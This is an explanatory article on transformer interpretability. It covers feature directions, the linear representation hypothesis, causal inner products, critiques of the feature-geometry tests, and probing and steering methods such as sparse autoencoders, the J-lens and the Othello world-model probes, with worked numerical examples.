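# How Transformers Represent Features as Directions and Shapes in Activation Space, and When They Do

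## What is a feature, and what does it mean for it to have a direction?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. As it processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. These numbers carry information about the text, such as which language it is in, whether a film review is favourable, or which day of the week it mentions. Researchers have found that much of this information has a simple geometric form. If we treat each list as the coordinates of a point, the points for favourable reviews tend to lie further along some fixed direction than the points for unfavourable ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists directions for sentiment, gender and the latitude of places, but a circle for the days of the week and a spiral for numbers.

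### One sentence through a transformer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "so long and thanks for", and "the" has 0.33. English tokens are mostly whole words, but a 12-word German title in the same textbook splits into 27 tokens.

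Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the transformer using the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The model first looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, which it learned in training. Every embedding in a given model has the same number of entries, which is 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and 4,096 in LLaMA-7B, one of the two models that *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* examines. To represent word order, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding, while LLaMA builds position into the attention step described next.

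A stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more, then transforms these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. To update the vector for "it", an attention head scores "it" and every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and computes a weighted sum over those tokens. In the textbook's illustration, "chicken" and "road" receive large weights because the pronoun could still refer to either at this point.

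The relevance score is a dot product, found by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The head first multiplies the token vectors by learned matrices to produce a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key, after some rescaling, determines that token's weight, and the head then adds up the values using these weights. The original transformer had eight such heads in parallel in every attention layer.

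The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. In the original transformer, it expanded the position's 512 numbers to 2,048 with one matrix, set the negative ones to zero, and reduced the result to 512 numbers with a second matrix. Without setting negative numbers to zero, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could compute only linear functions of its input.

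Neither layer replaces the vector it works on; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this running total the centre of their account and called it the residual stream. At any depth, the stream at a token position is simply a sum:

residual stream = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the latest layer

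In their terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever one layer writes stays there for all later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it. An activation vector is the contents of the stream at one token position and one layer. Activation space, which many authors call latent space, is the space of all possible activation vectors at that layer.

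After the last block the model has to get from the activation vector at "it" to a prediction. For this it has a second stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. The dot product of the final activation vector with a token's unembedding vector is that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

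Suppose only three tokens were possible, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Attention heads use the same function to convert relevance scores into weights.

### Projections, angles and subspaces

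Lee and colleagues use "feature" for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in a model's internal vectors or to change by altering those vectors. Questions of geometry need a slightly narrower definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as language, sentiment or month. A feature has a direction if activation vectors shift along one fixed line as the feature becomes stronger or weaker, more or less regardless of what else the text is about.

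Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let an activation vector be h = (2, 1, 0), and let the direction for favourable sentiment be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and v has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A vector of length 1 is a unit vector and serves to mark a direction. The projection of h onto v is their dot product:

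h · v = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 2.0

This number is how far h extends along v. If v really is the sentiment direction, it also measures how favourable the text is in the model's representation. Adding three times v to h gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), whose projection onto v is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5.0, which is 3 higher than before.

Reading the projection is called probing. Researchers don't know v in advance, so they fit it to labelled examples, usually together with a constant, and the fitted function is called a linear probe. Adding the vector is called steering, and 3v in the example is a steering vector. Probing and steering support different conclusions, because a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

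The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Here h has length √5 ≈ 2.24, so its cosine with v is 2.0 / 2.24 = 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees.

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. This matters for steering because adding a multiple of one vector doesn't change the projection onto the other. For example, suppose the unit vector u = (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is orthogonal to v, represents the formality of the text. The projection of h onto u is 1.0, and it is still 1.0 after we add 3v, so the model represents the text as more favourable but equally formal. If formality were instead represented by (1, 0, 0), which is not orthogonal to v, adding 3v would also raise the formality projection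 from 2.0 to 3.8.

One vector can also hold several features at once. In the example, the activation h equals 2v + 1u, which is two units of favourable sentiment plus one unit of formality. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* describes the general case, in which an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

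The sums of multiples of v and u form a plane through zero. Such a plane is a two-dimensional subspace, a line through zero is a one-dimensional subspace, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has subspaces of every size up to 4,096. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single attention head typically handles a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with one another. Subspaces are also needed to describe features that are not directions. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, and a single projection cannot fully describe it because points on opposite sides can project to the same value.

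Elhage and colleagues give a reason to look for directions in the residual stream instead of expecting a single entry of the activation vector to represent a feature such as sentiment. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Every entry would be different, but dot products and angles would stay the same. The architecture therefore gives individual entries no special status.

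### Word vectors and the analogy test

The idea that a direction can carry meaning predates the transformer and comes from word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur around it. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the word vectors inside a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, and found that a given relationship between words corresponded to a roughly constant offset. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives an offset that represents the change from male to female, and adding this offset to the vector for "king" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". The four word vectors roughly form a parallelogram, a pattern that theorists soon connected with how often words occur near one another.

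In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned the observation into a large test. For example, to find the word that is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big", one computes biggest − big + small and searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Only "smallest" counts as correct. The test set, often called the Google test, has 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 about grammar. A year later, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reported 75.0% accuracy on these questions for their own word vectors, computed from 42 billion tokens of text. Chance contributes almost nothing to such a score, because vocabularies for these vectors typically contain hundreds of thousands of words, any of which could be returned as the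 answer.

The search, however, leaves out the three words in the question. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) put them back in, using vectors from a method similar to that of Mikolov and colleagues. The nearest word was then the starting word, the counterpart of "king", in 93% of cases, and the counterpart of "woman" in another 5%. The offsets are often short compared with the distances between words, so the sum stays close to the starting word. Linzen also tried ignoring the offset and returning whichever word was closest to the starting word. This got 70% of plurals right, presumably because "bananas" is next to "banana" anyway. The full method beat this shortcut in every category, and by 36 percentage points overall, so consistent offsets do exist, but the headline scores overstate the evidence for them.

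Analogy scores also depend on which relations are tested. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built BATS, a larger and more balanced test with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. GloVe vectors that they trained with the original settings on their own text collection scored 80.4% on the older Google test and 28.5% on BATS. The scores differ partly because the Google test relies heavily on a few easy relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals.

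The results for each relation are more informative than either average. Gladkova and colleagues also tested the offset method on a different set of vectors, computed from word counts. It scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 3% on parts and wholes (such as "car" and "engine") and 0% on pairs like "life" and "lifeless". It scored 25% on male and female terms, the relation that made the method famous. They point out that a low score may mean that the vectors don't encode the relation, or that they encode it in a form that a constant offset cannot retrieve.

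Word vectors are also much simpler than transformer activations. The word "bank" has one word vector, whether the text is about rivers or money. In a transformer, its vector starts out the same in every text, then changes from layer to layer as attention brings in information from earlier words such as "pond". Each layer therefore has its own activation space, and there is a far wider range of features to look for, up to the tone of a whole passage. The idea that features are directions has still carried over to transformers, where it is called the linear representation hypothesis. There are several versions of this hypothesis, and some make much stronger claims than others.

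Researchers are still working out which features lie along directions, which form circles, spirals or other shapes, and which have no form that anyone has recognised. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives examples of all of these. The training objective and the statistics of the training text may both influence which form a feature takes, but Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet explain why a feature is linear in one model, layer and dataset and not in another. Whether a feature has a direction also matters in practice. If honesty or sentiment has one, a probe could monitor it and a steering vector could change it without retraining. How well that works depends on whether the researcher has found the right direction, whether the model uses it, and what else lies along it.

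## What exactly does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defined a representation as linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The definition requires only the step from features to activation vector to be linear. For example, a model can use a nonlinear calculation to detect that a review is sarcastic, as long as sarcasm then shifts the activation vector along a fixed direction. The definition does not specify whether every feature must correspond to a direction, or what evidence would show that a particular feature does.

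### All features, or some

Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguished a strong reading of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak reading, that some of them are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak reading well supported and the strong one speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better than "could be wrong" in the title.

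The difference matters for safety because one proposal is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe, which makes little sense if some of the model's knowledge has no direction of its own. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. When it chooses a strong move over a weak one, part of the difference between them may be readable from the network that rates positions. But much of the program's strength comes from the search, so the fact that one move is better may not be stored anywhere. Smith also points out that a feature can have a direction without meaning anything to a human reader. An example would be a counter that tracks steps in an internal procedure, since it matches nothing in the input or output.

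Taken literally, the strong version already has counterexamples, such as the circles for days and months that Engels, Michaud and colleagues describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that a feature without a direction wasn't one of the "some". Evidence for one feature also doesn't carry over to the next. Even the same feature name can mean different things, as when "gender" refers to the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and a model's assumptions about nurses in another. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested.

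Authors also use the labels "strong" and "weak" differently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "strong" for the claim that "all or the vast majority" of features are linear. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), a "weak" linear representation means that a flat boundary in activation space separates the examples with a feature from those without it, regardless of how many features are linear. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

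### Adding features and scaling them

*Toy Models* also described an activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. Chris Olah, one of its authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this had run two claims together. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah breaks down into two tenets:

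- **Composition as addition.** The model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** A more intense version of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

A feature can satisfy both tenets without being one-dimensional. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle around zero. Moving around the circle changes the day, and moving outwards along a ray from the centre makes the same day more intense. Each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday". Olah therefore argues that successful probes and steering vectors are evidence for mathematical linearity but don't show how many dimensions a feature has. Olah also considers linearity more important than one-dimensionality, because most interpretability methods would need little change if features had several dimensions, but researchers would have to start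 again if features did not add and scale.

The scaling tenet fits poorly with features that represent quantities. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that encode the presence of something from those that encode a value. If a model stores the cosine of an angle along some direction, doubling a value of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is neither a more intense 0.8 nor the cosine of any angle. Latitude may be another case, since a longer vector along its direction would mean a place further north.

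Olah considered adding a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat this as a separate claim, which they call linear accessibility. It does not follow from addition and scaling, because when many feature directions overlap, projecting onto one also picks up some of the others.

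### Three meanings of "linear" for a pair like male and female

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out the mathematics for concepts with two values, such as male and female. They define a concept as anything about the next word that could change while everything else stays the same. Word pairs like "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", specify the male-female concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and English-to-French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

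Let h be the final activation vector and u(queen) the unembedding vector of "queen". Park and colleagues found three ideas of linear representation in the literature. The subspace idea is that the differences between paired words all point the same way:

u(queen) − u(king) = a × r
u(woman) − u(man) = b × r

Here r is one fixed vector for the concept, and a and b are positive numbers. This is the parallelogram pattern from word vectors, except that the parallel sides may differ in length.

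The measurement idea is that a linear function of h gives the model's log-odds between the two values. This follows from the subspace idea, because softmax makes the log-odds equal to the difference between the two scores:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = a × (h · r)

The same r also distinguishes "man" from "woman". Because r comes from pairs of words that differ only in gender, it may differ from the direction a fitted probe finds. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, a gender probe could learn to rely partly on signs of French.

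The intervention idea is that adding some vector s to h changes this concept and no other. Park and colleagues define s using pairs of contexts that change the odds of male against female but leave every separable concept unchanged, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding c × s to h raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c × a × (s · r). So s · r must be positive, and s · r′ must be zero for the vector r′ of any separable concept, such as English-to-French.

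We use the vector r to read a concept and the vector s to change it. Whether they point in the same direction depends on how we choose to measure angles.

### Why training does not fix the angles

Rotating the whole activation space leaves all angles as they were. At the final layer, however, far more drastic changes than a rotation have no effect on the model's predictions. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every unembedding vector by A and every final activation vector by the inverse of A, transposed (with rows and columns swapped). The scores stay the same:

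(A⁻ᵀh) · (Au) = hᵀA⁻¹Au = h · u

Every probability therefore stays the same too. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for every version.

Suppose A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the male-to-female vector is r = (1, 0), and the English-to-French vector is r′ = (0, 1). These vectors are orthogonal. Multiplying by A leaves r unchanged but moves r′ to (1, 1), so the angle between them is now 45 degrees and their cosine is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The activation vector h = (2, 3) has dot products of 2 and 3 with the original pair. The compensating matrix turns h into (2, 1), which has the same dot products with the new pair. The two versions of the model therefore make identical predictions, but someone comparing cosines would conclude that gender and language are unrelated in the first version and overlap heavily in the second.

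The choice also affects steering. In the second version, adding r = (1, 0) to h raises the projections for both gender and French by 1. The vector that changes gender alone is s = (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with r and 0 with r′.

Park and colleagues respond by choosing the geometry to fit the concepts. An inner product is a generalised dot product of the form rᵀMr′, where M is a fixed matrix, and the ordinary dot product is the case where M changes nothing. They define a causal inner product as one that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. To estimate it without knowing all the concepts, they assume that when we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (In running text the two might well be correlated.) From this they derive a family of possible matrices, with one free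 number for each dimension. They have no principle for setting these numbers, and take the simplest choice:

causal inner product of r and r′ = rᵀC⁻¹r′

C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. It describes how much each coordinate of these vectors varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together.

Suppose the entries of the original unembedding vectors in the example were uncorrelated and had a variance of 1. After multiplication by A, the matrix C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal again. C⁻¹r is (1, −1), which is the steering vector s from above. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, a concept's reading and steering vectors correspond to each other under a causal inner product, and that with their estimate of this inner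 product, s = C⁻¹r. One can therefore compute a steering vector from pairs of words, which are much easier to find than pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one respect.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They used 22 relations from BATS, the analogy test by Gladkova and colleagues, plus four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and rare words, such as "bad" and "terrible". For each concept, they averaged the difference vectors of all word pairs except one and measured how far the remaining pair's difference vector extended along that average. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs were much better aligned with the average than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, on which the offset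 method had also failed with older word vectors.

Most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal under the estimated inner product. The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as the ten about verbs and the four about languages. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all nouns.

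The directions also worked for reading and steering. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from pairs of words, could tell French Wikipedia passages apart from Spanish passages, while the male-to-female direction could not. For steering, the team added growing multiples of the male-to-female vector after the words "Long live the". The most likely next word was "king" at first, "Queen" at a multiple of 0.1 and "queen" at 0.2. At 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five. In another test, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king".

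These steering results are less independent of the alignment test than they look. At the final layer, adding a multiple of r changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by that multiple times the causal inner product of r with u(queen) − u(king), which is essentially what the alignment test measures. Likewise, the odds of "King" against "king" barely change because the two concepts are nearly orthogonal.

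As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory's proofs also cover only the activation vector just before the unembedding, because they need the softmax formula. But most probing and steering experiments get their best results in the middle layers, for features such as sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness, and nobody has yet explained why.

### From pairs to categories and hierarchies

Some features, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite the way "male" does. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to these features by representing each as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with several members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, then becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. This polytope is the convex hull of the members'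 vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If the model can produce any split of probability among the members, the polytope is a simplex, which is a line segment for two members, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

For hierarchies, the theory predicts that the vector for a general concept is orthogonal to the difference between it and the vector for a more specific concept. Let animal be (2, 0), bird (2, 1) and fish (2, −1). Bird minus animal is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to animal. Bird minus fish is (0, 2), so adding it to fish gives bird without changing the projection onto animal. This changes which kind of animal is represented, but not whether it is an animal. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and reported that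 the predictions held. The published version of the paper also covers LLaMA-3.

### Random concepts pass the same tests

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with concepts that ought to fail it. In a set of emotions, the vectors for joy words were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. A deliberately nonsensical set of five categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated objects, showed the same right angles and also formed simplices. Concepts in a model with random, untrained unembedding vectors did too.

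Part of the explanation is that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. A handful of random points in such a space will also almost always form a simplex, because they almost never line up in a way that would flatten the shape.

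Using the inverse covariance matrix is equivalent to whitening, which stretches and squeezes the space until the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions. This pushes the vectors towards right angles. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any hierarchy would then pass the orthogonality test. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, the letters a to f, represented by six orthogonal vectors of length 1. The letters a, b and c form a group whose vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the group vector from the vector for a leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the dot product of this difference with the group vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The two are therefore orthogonal, as in the bird and animal example, even though the group is meaningless. Real models have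 more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately.

According to Lee and colleagues, Park, Choe and colleagues replied by showing that the difference between the vectors for mammal and animal is nearly orthogonal to the animal vector, but that this fails when a random vector replaces the animal vector. Lee and colleagues are not persuaded, because the mammal vector is already almost orthogonal to a random vector v. The dot product of (mammal − v) with v is therefore roughly minus the squared length of v, which can't be zero. The comparison does show that the mammal vector contains the animal vector in a way that it doesn't contain an unrelated one. But the letter a would also pass this test, because a belongs to its own group by definition.

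The objection undermines the right angles and the polytopes as evidence that a model has learned anything about concepts. It does not apply to the alignment of word pairs in LLaMA-2, because that test included random pairs for comparison and they did not align. Chance also would not produce the overlaps among related concepts, such as the language pairs.

There is separate evidence that unembedding vectors reflect hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) took small family trees of words from WordNet and found the directions along which their vectors vary most. In a tree of organisms, one leading direction separated animals from plants, and the next ones separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this in Gemma 2B and also in word2vec, a much simpler method for making word vectors. They explain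 the pattern by the fact that words close together in the hierarchy occur near each other more often. They argue that it need not reflect exact right angles or any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

### Stating a claim that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues conclude from such disputes that "Is the hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose that researchers specify, for every claim, a model, a location in it (such as a layer), one feature, and the distribution of texts on which to test the claim. Researchers should also specify whether the claim is about how a representation forms or how it is used.

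Formation means that the feature is there to be read. Let h(x) be the activation vector for text x at the chosen location, and y(x) the true value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

average over texts x of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where the loss is a measure of error and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. For a classifier, the left-hand side can simply be the share of wrong answers. "At layer 15 of this model, a linear probe gets the sentiment of at least 90% of film reviews right" is a claim of this form, and an experiment could refute it.

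A model uses a representation if its later computation relies on it. A probe alone can't show this. A researcher has to alter the activation vector and check that the output changes as it would if the feature had a different value. Many papers cite the hypothesis as a general justification for linear methods, even though the evidence for it comes from layers or features other than the ones they study, or from experiments that tested a different kind of claim.

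Whether a feature is linearly readable can depend on exactly how it is defined. Nanda and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Days of the week are another example. If they lie on a circle in the order of the week, no single projection can give the day as a number from 1 to 7. A probe with one score per day could still pick the right day every time, which would satisfy the formula. Linear readability is therefore a weaker property than having a single direction.

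*Behavior Is Not Representation* tests a different falsifiable version of the hypothesis. Shukla reasons that if steering vectors encode concepts, a sparse autoencoder should be able to recover those concepts from them. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.) In tests on 950 concepts, with four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of a Gemma 2 model, the right dictionary entry was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The prediction clearly failed, but the result doesn't show whether the concepts were missing from the steering vectors or from the dictionary.

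Naming the model, location, feature and texts still leaves the geometry open. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim must also specify which changes of coordinates count as mere redescriptions of the same representation. (A group, in mathematics, is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo.) The larger the collection, the fewer properties survive:

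| Changes that count as redescription | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Dimension of a subspace; whether two subspaces intersect | Angles, lengths |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Also angles and cosines | Lengths, distances |
| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | Also distances and the lengths of steering vectors | Individual entries |

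Their complete specification has four parts: the permitted changes of coordinates, the kind of object that represents the feature, the procedure for finding it, and the property the researcher claims it has. The kind of object matters because probes and steering vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates. When a matrix A acts on the activation vectors, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Software stores both as lists of the same length, and researchers often compare them by cosine or use one in place of the other. Yao and colleagues accept the cosine comparison if the researcher commits to a particular geometry. Adding a probe's weights to the activations also requires a fixed scale of length.

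Sometimes the architecture determines which changes of coordinates we must consider. Within an attention head, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the relevance scores the same. The transformation can therefore change the cosine similarities between keys without changing what the model computes. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but two versions of a model that make identical predictions could discard the keys of different tokens, so the cosine similarities cannot explain the model's computation.

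Yao and colleagues agree that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in it are facts about the model people actually use. But they ask for evidence that such angles recur across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion from them. They also think their approach clarifies the dispute between Park and Golechha by making it about which inner product can support a claim of orthogonality. That question doesn't affect the formation claim of Lee and colleagues, which needs no inner product. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activation vectors, replacing W with WA⁻¹ in the probe gives exactly the same values.

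## How are feature directions found, and does the model use them?

To test a claim such as "sentiment has a direction at layer 15", a researcher must first find that direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some methods start from texts that people have labelled, and others start from unlabelled text or the model's own output. These methods rely on different assumptions and can produce different vectors for the same feature.

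### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method is the difference of means. To find a sentiment direction, we run a few hundred positive and negative film reviews through the model, store the activation vector at the last token of each, and subtract the negative average from the positive one.

A linear probe uses the same data but searches for the vector that best separates the two groups. It turns an activation vector h into a probability:

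P(favourable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The direction is w, and the researcher tests it on reviews not used in the fitting.

The two methods can disagree even with perfect data. Suppose the favourable and unfavourable reviews form two clouds of the same shape, and the difference of their means is (2, 1). Within each cloud, the second coordinate rises by 1 on average when the first rises by 2. The ideal probe then points along (1, 0), because once we know the first coordinate, the second adds no information about sentiment. The difference of means includes everything that changes with the feature on average, whether or not it helps to tell the groups apart.

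Both methods assume that the groups differ only in the feature of interest. If the favourable reviews are also longer, either vector may partly measure length.

### Directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. For each direction dᵢ in its dictionary, it learns a second vector eᵢ that determines how strongly the direction is active:

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)
h ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

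Training brings the sum as close to h as possible, while a penalty keeps most of the strengths aᵢ at zero. Someone then has to work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes the well-known example of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it steered the model's answers towards the bridge. The method assumes that activation vectors are sums of a few directions, and it produces a dictionary even if they are not.

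The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from how an activation vector influences the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced it to general readers on 6 July 2026.

Suppose we change the activation vector at some layer by a tiny amount. The final activation vectors at that position and at later ones then change too. For tiny changes this relationship is linear, so a matrix, the Jacobian, describes it. The matrix differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and 1,000 passages of text. This gives one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying h by J estimates the final activation vector that h tends to lead to, and the unembedding vectors turn this into a score for every token. Leaving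 out a normalisation step, the formula is:

score of token i = u(i) · (Jh) = (Jᵀu(i)) · h

The token's J-lens vector, Jᵀu(i), is its unembedding vector translated into the coordinates of an earlier layer. For example, if the later layers of a two-dimensional model swap the two coordinates on average, a token with the unembedding vector (1, 0) has the J-lens vector (0, 1). An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding vectors directly to earlier layers, so it would read this token from the wrong coordinate.

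The J-lens relies on the assumptions that the effect of a tiny change also holds for larger ones, and that an average over many texts applies to the text being analyzed. It can find only concepts with one-token names, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that a sum of a few J-lens vectors, typically up to 25, can represent. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

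Within these limits, the J-lens works better than earlier methods. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, and on all six the J-lens ranked the correct word for that step higher than the logit lens did. A third method, the tuned lens, fits a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. It did worst because it tended to return the final answer instead of the steps leading to it.

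### Black and white, or mine and yours

All of these methods can miss a feature if the researcher defines it differently from how the model represents it. The best-known example is a model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained this model only to predict legal next moves, without any description of the board. Nonlinear probes could still read the board state from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the probe labels from black and white to "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours".

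| Probe | Accuracy at first layer | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained model | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the black-and-white probe starts out barely better than that baseline. This is because the players take turns. Suppose a black disc has a projection of +1 on the "mine" direction when black is about to move. One move later, the same disc belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, and its projection is −1. Over a whole game, the projection alone is therefore almost useless for predicting colour. Recovering the colour requires multiplying the projection by +1 when black is about to move and by −1 when white is, and a linear probe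 cannot compute that product.

The probe can still identify empty squares, which are the same under both definitions. If it identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about 73% over a game in which the board fills from 4 discs to 64. That is close to the 75% it reached.

Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they flipped a disc by adding its "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

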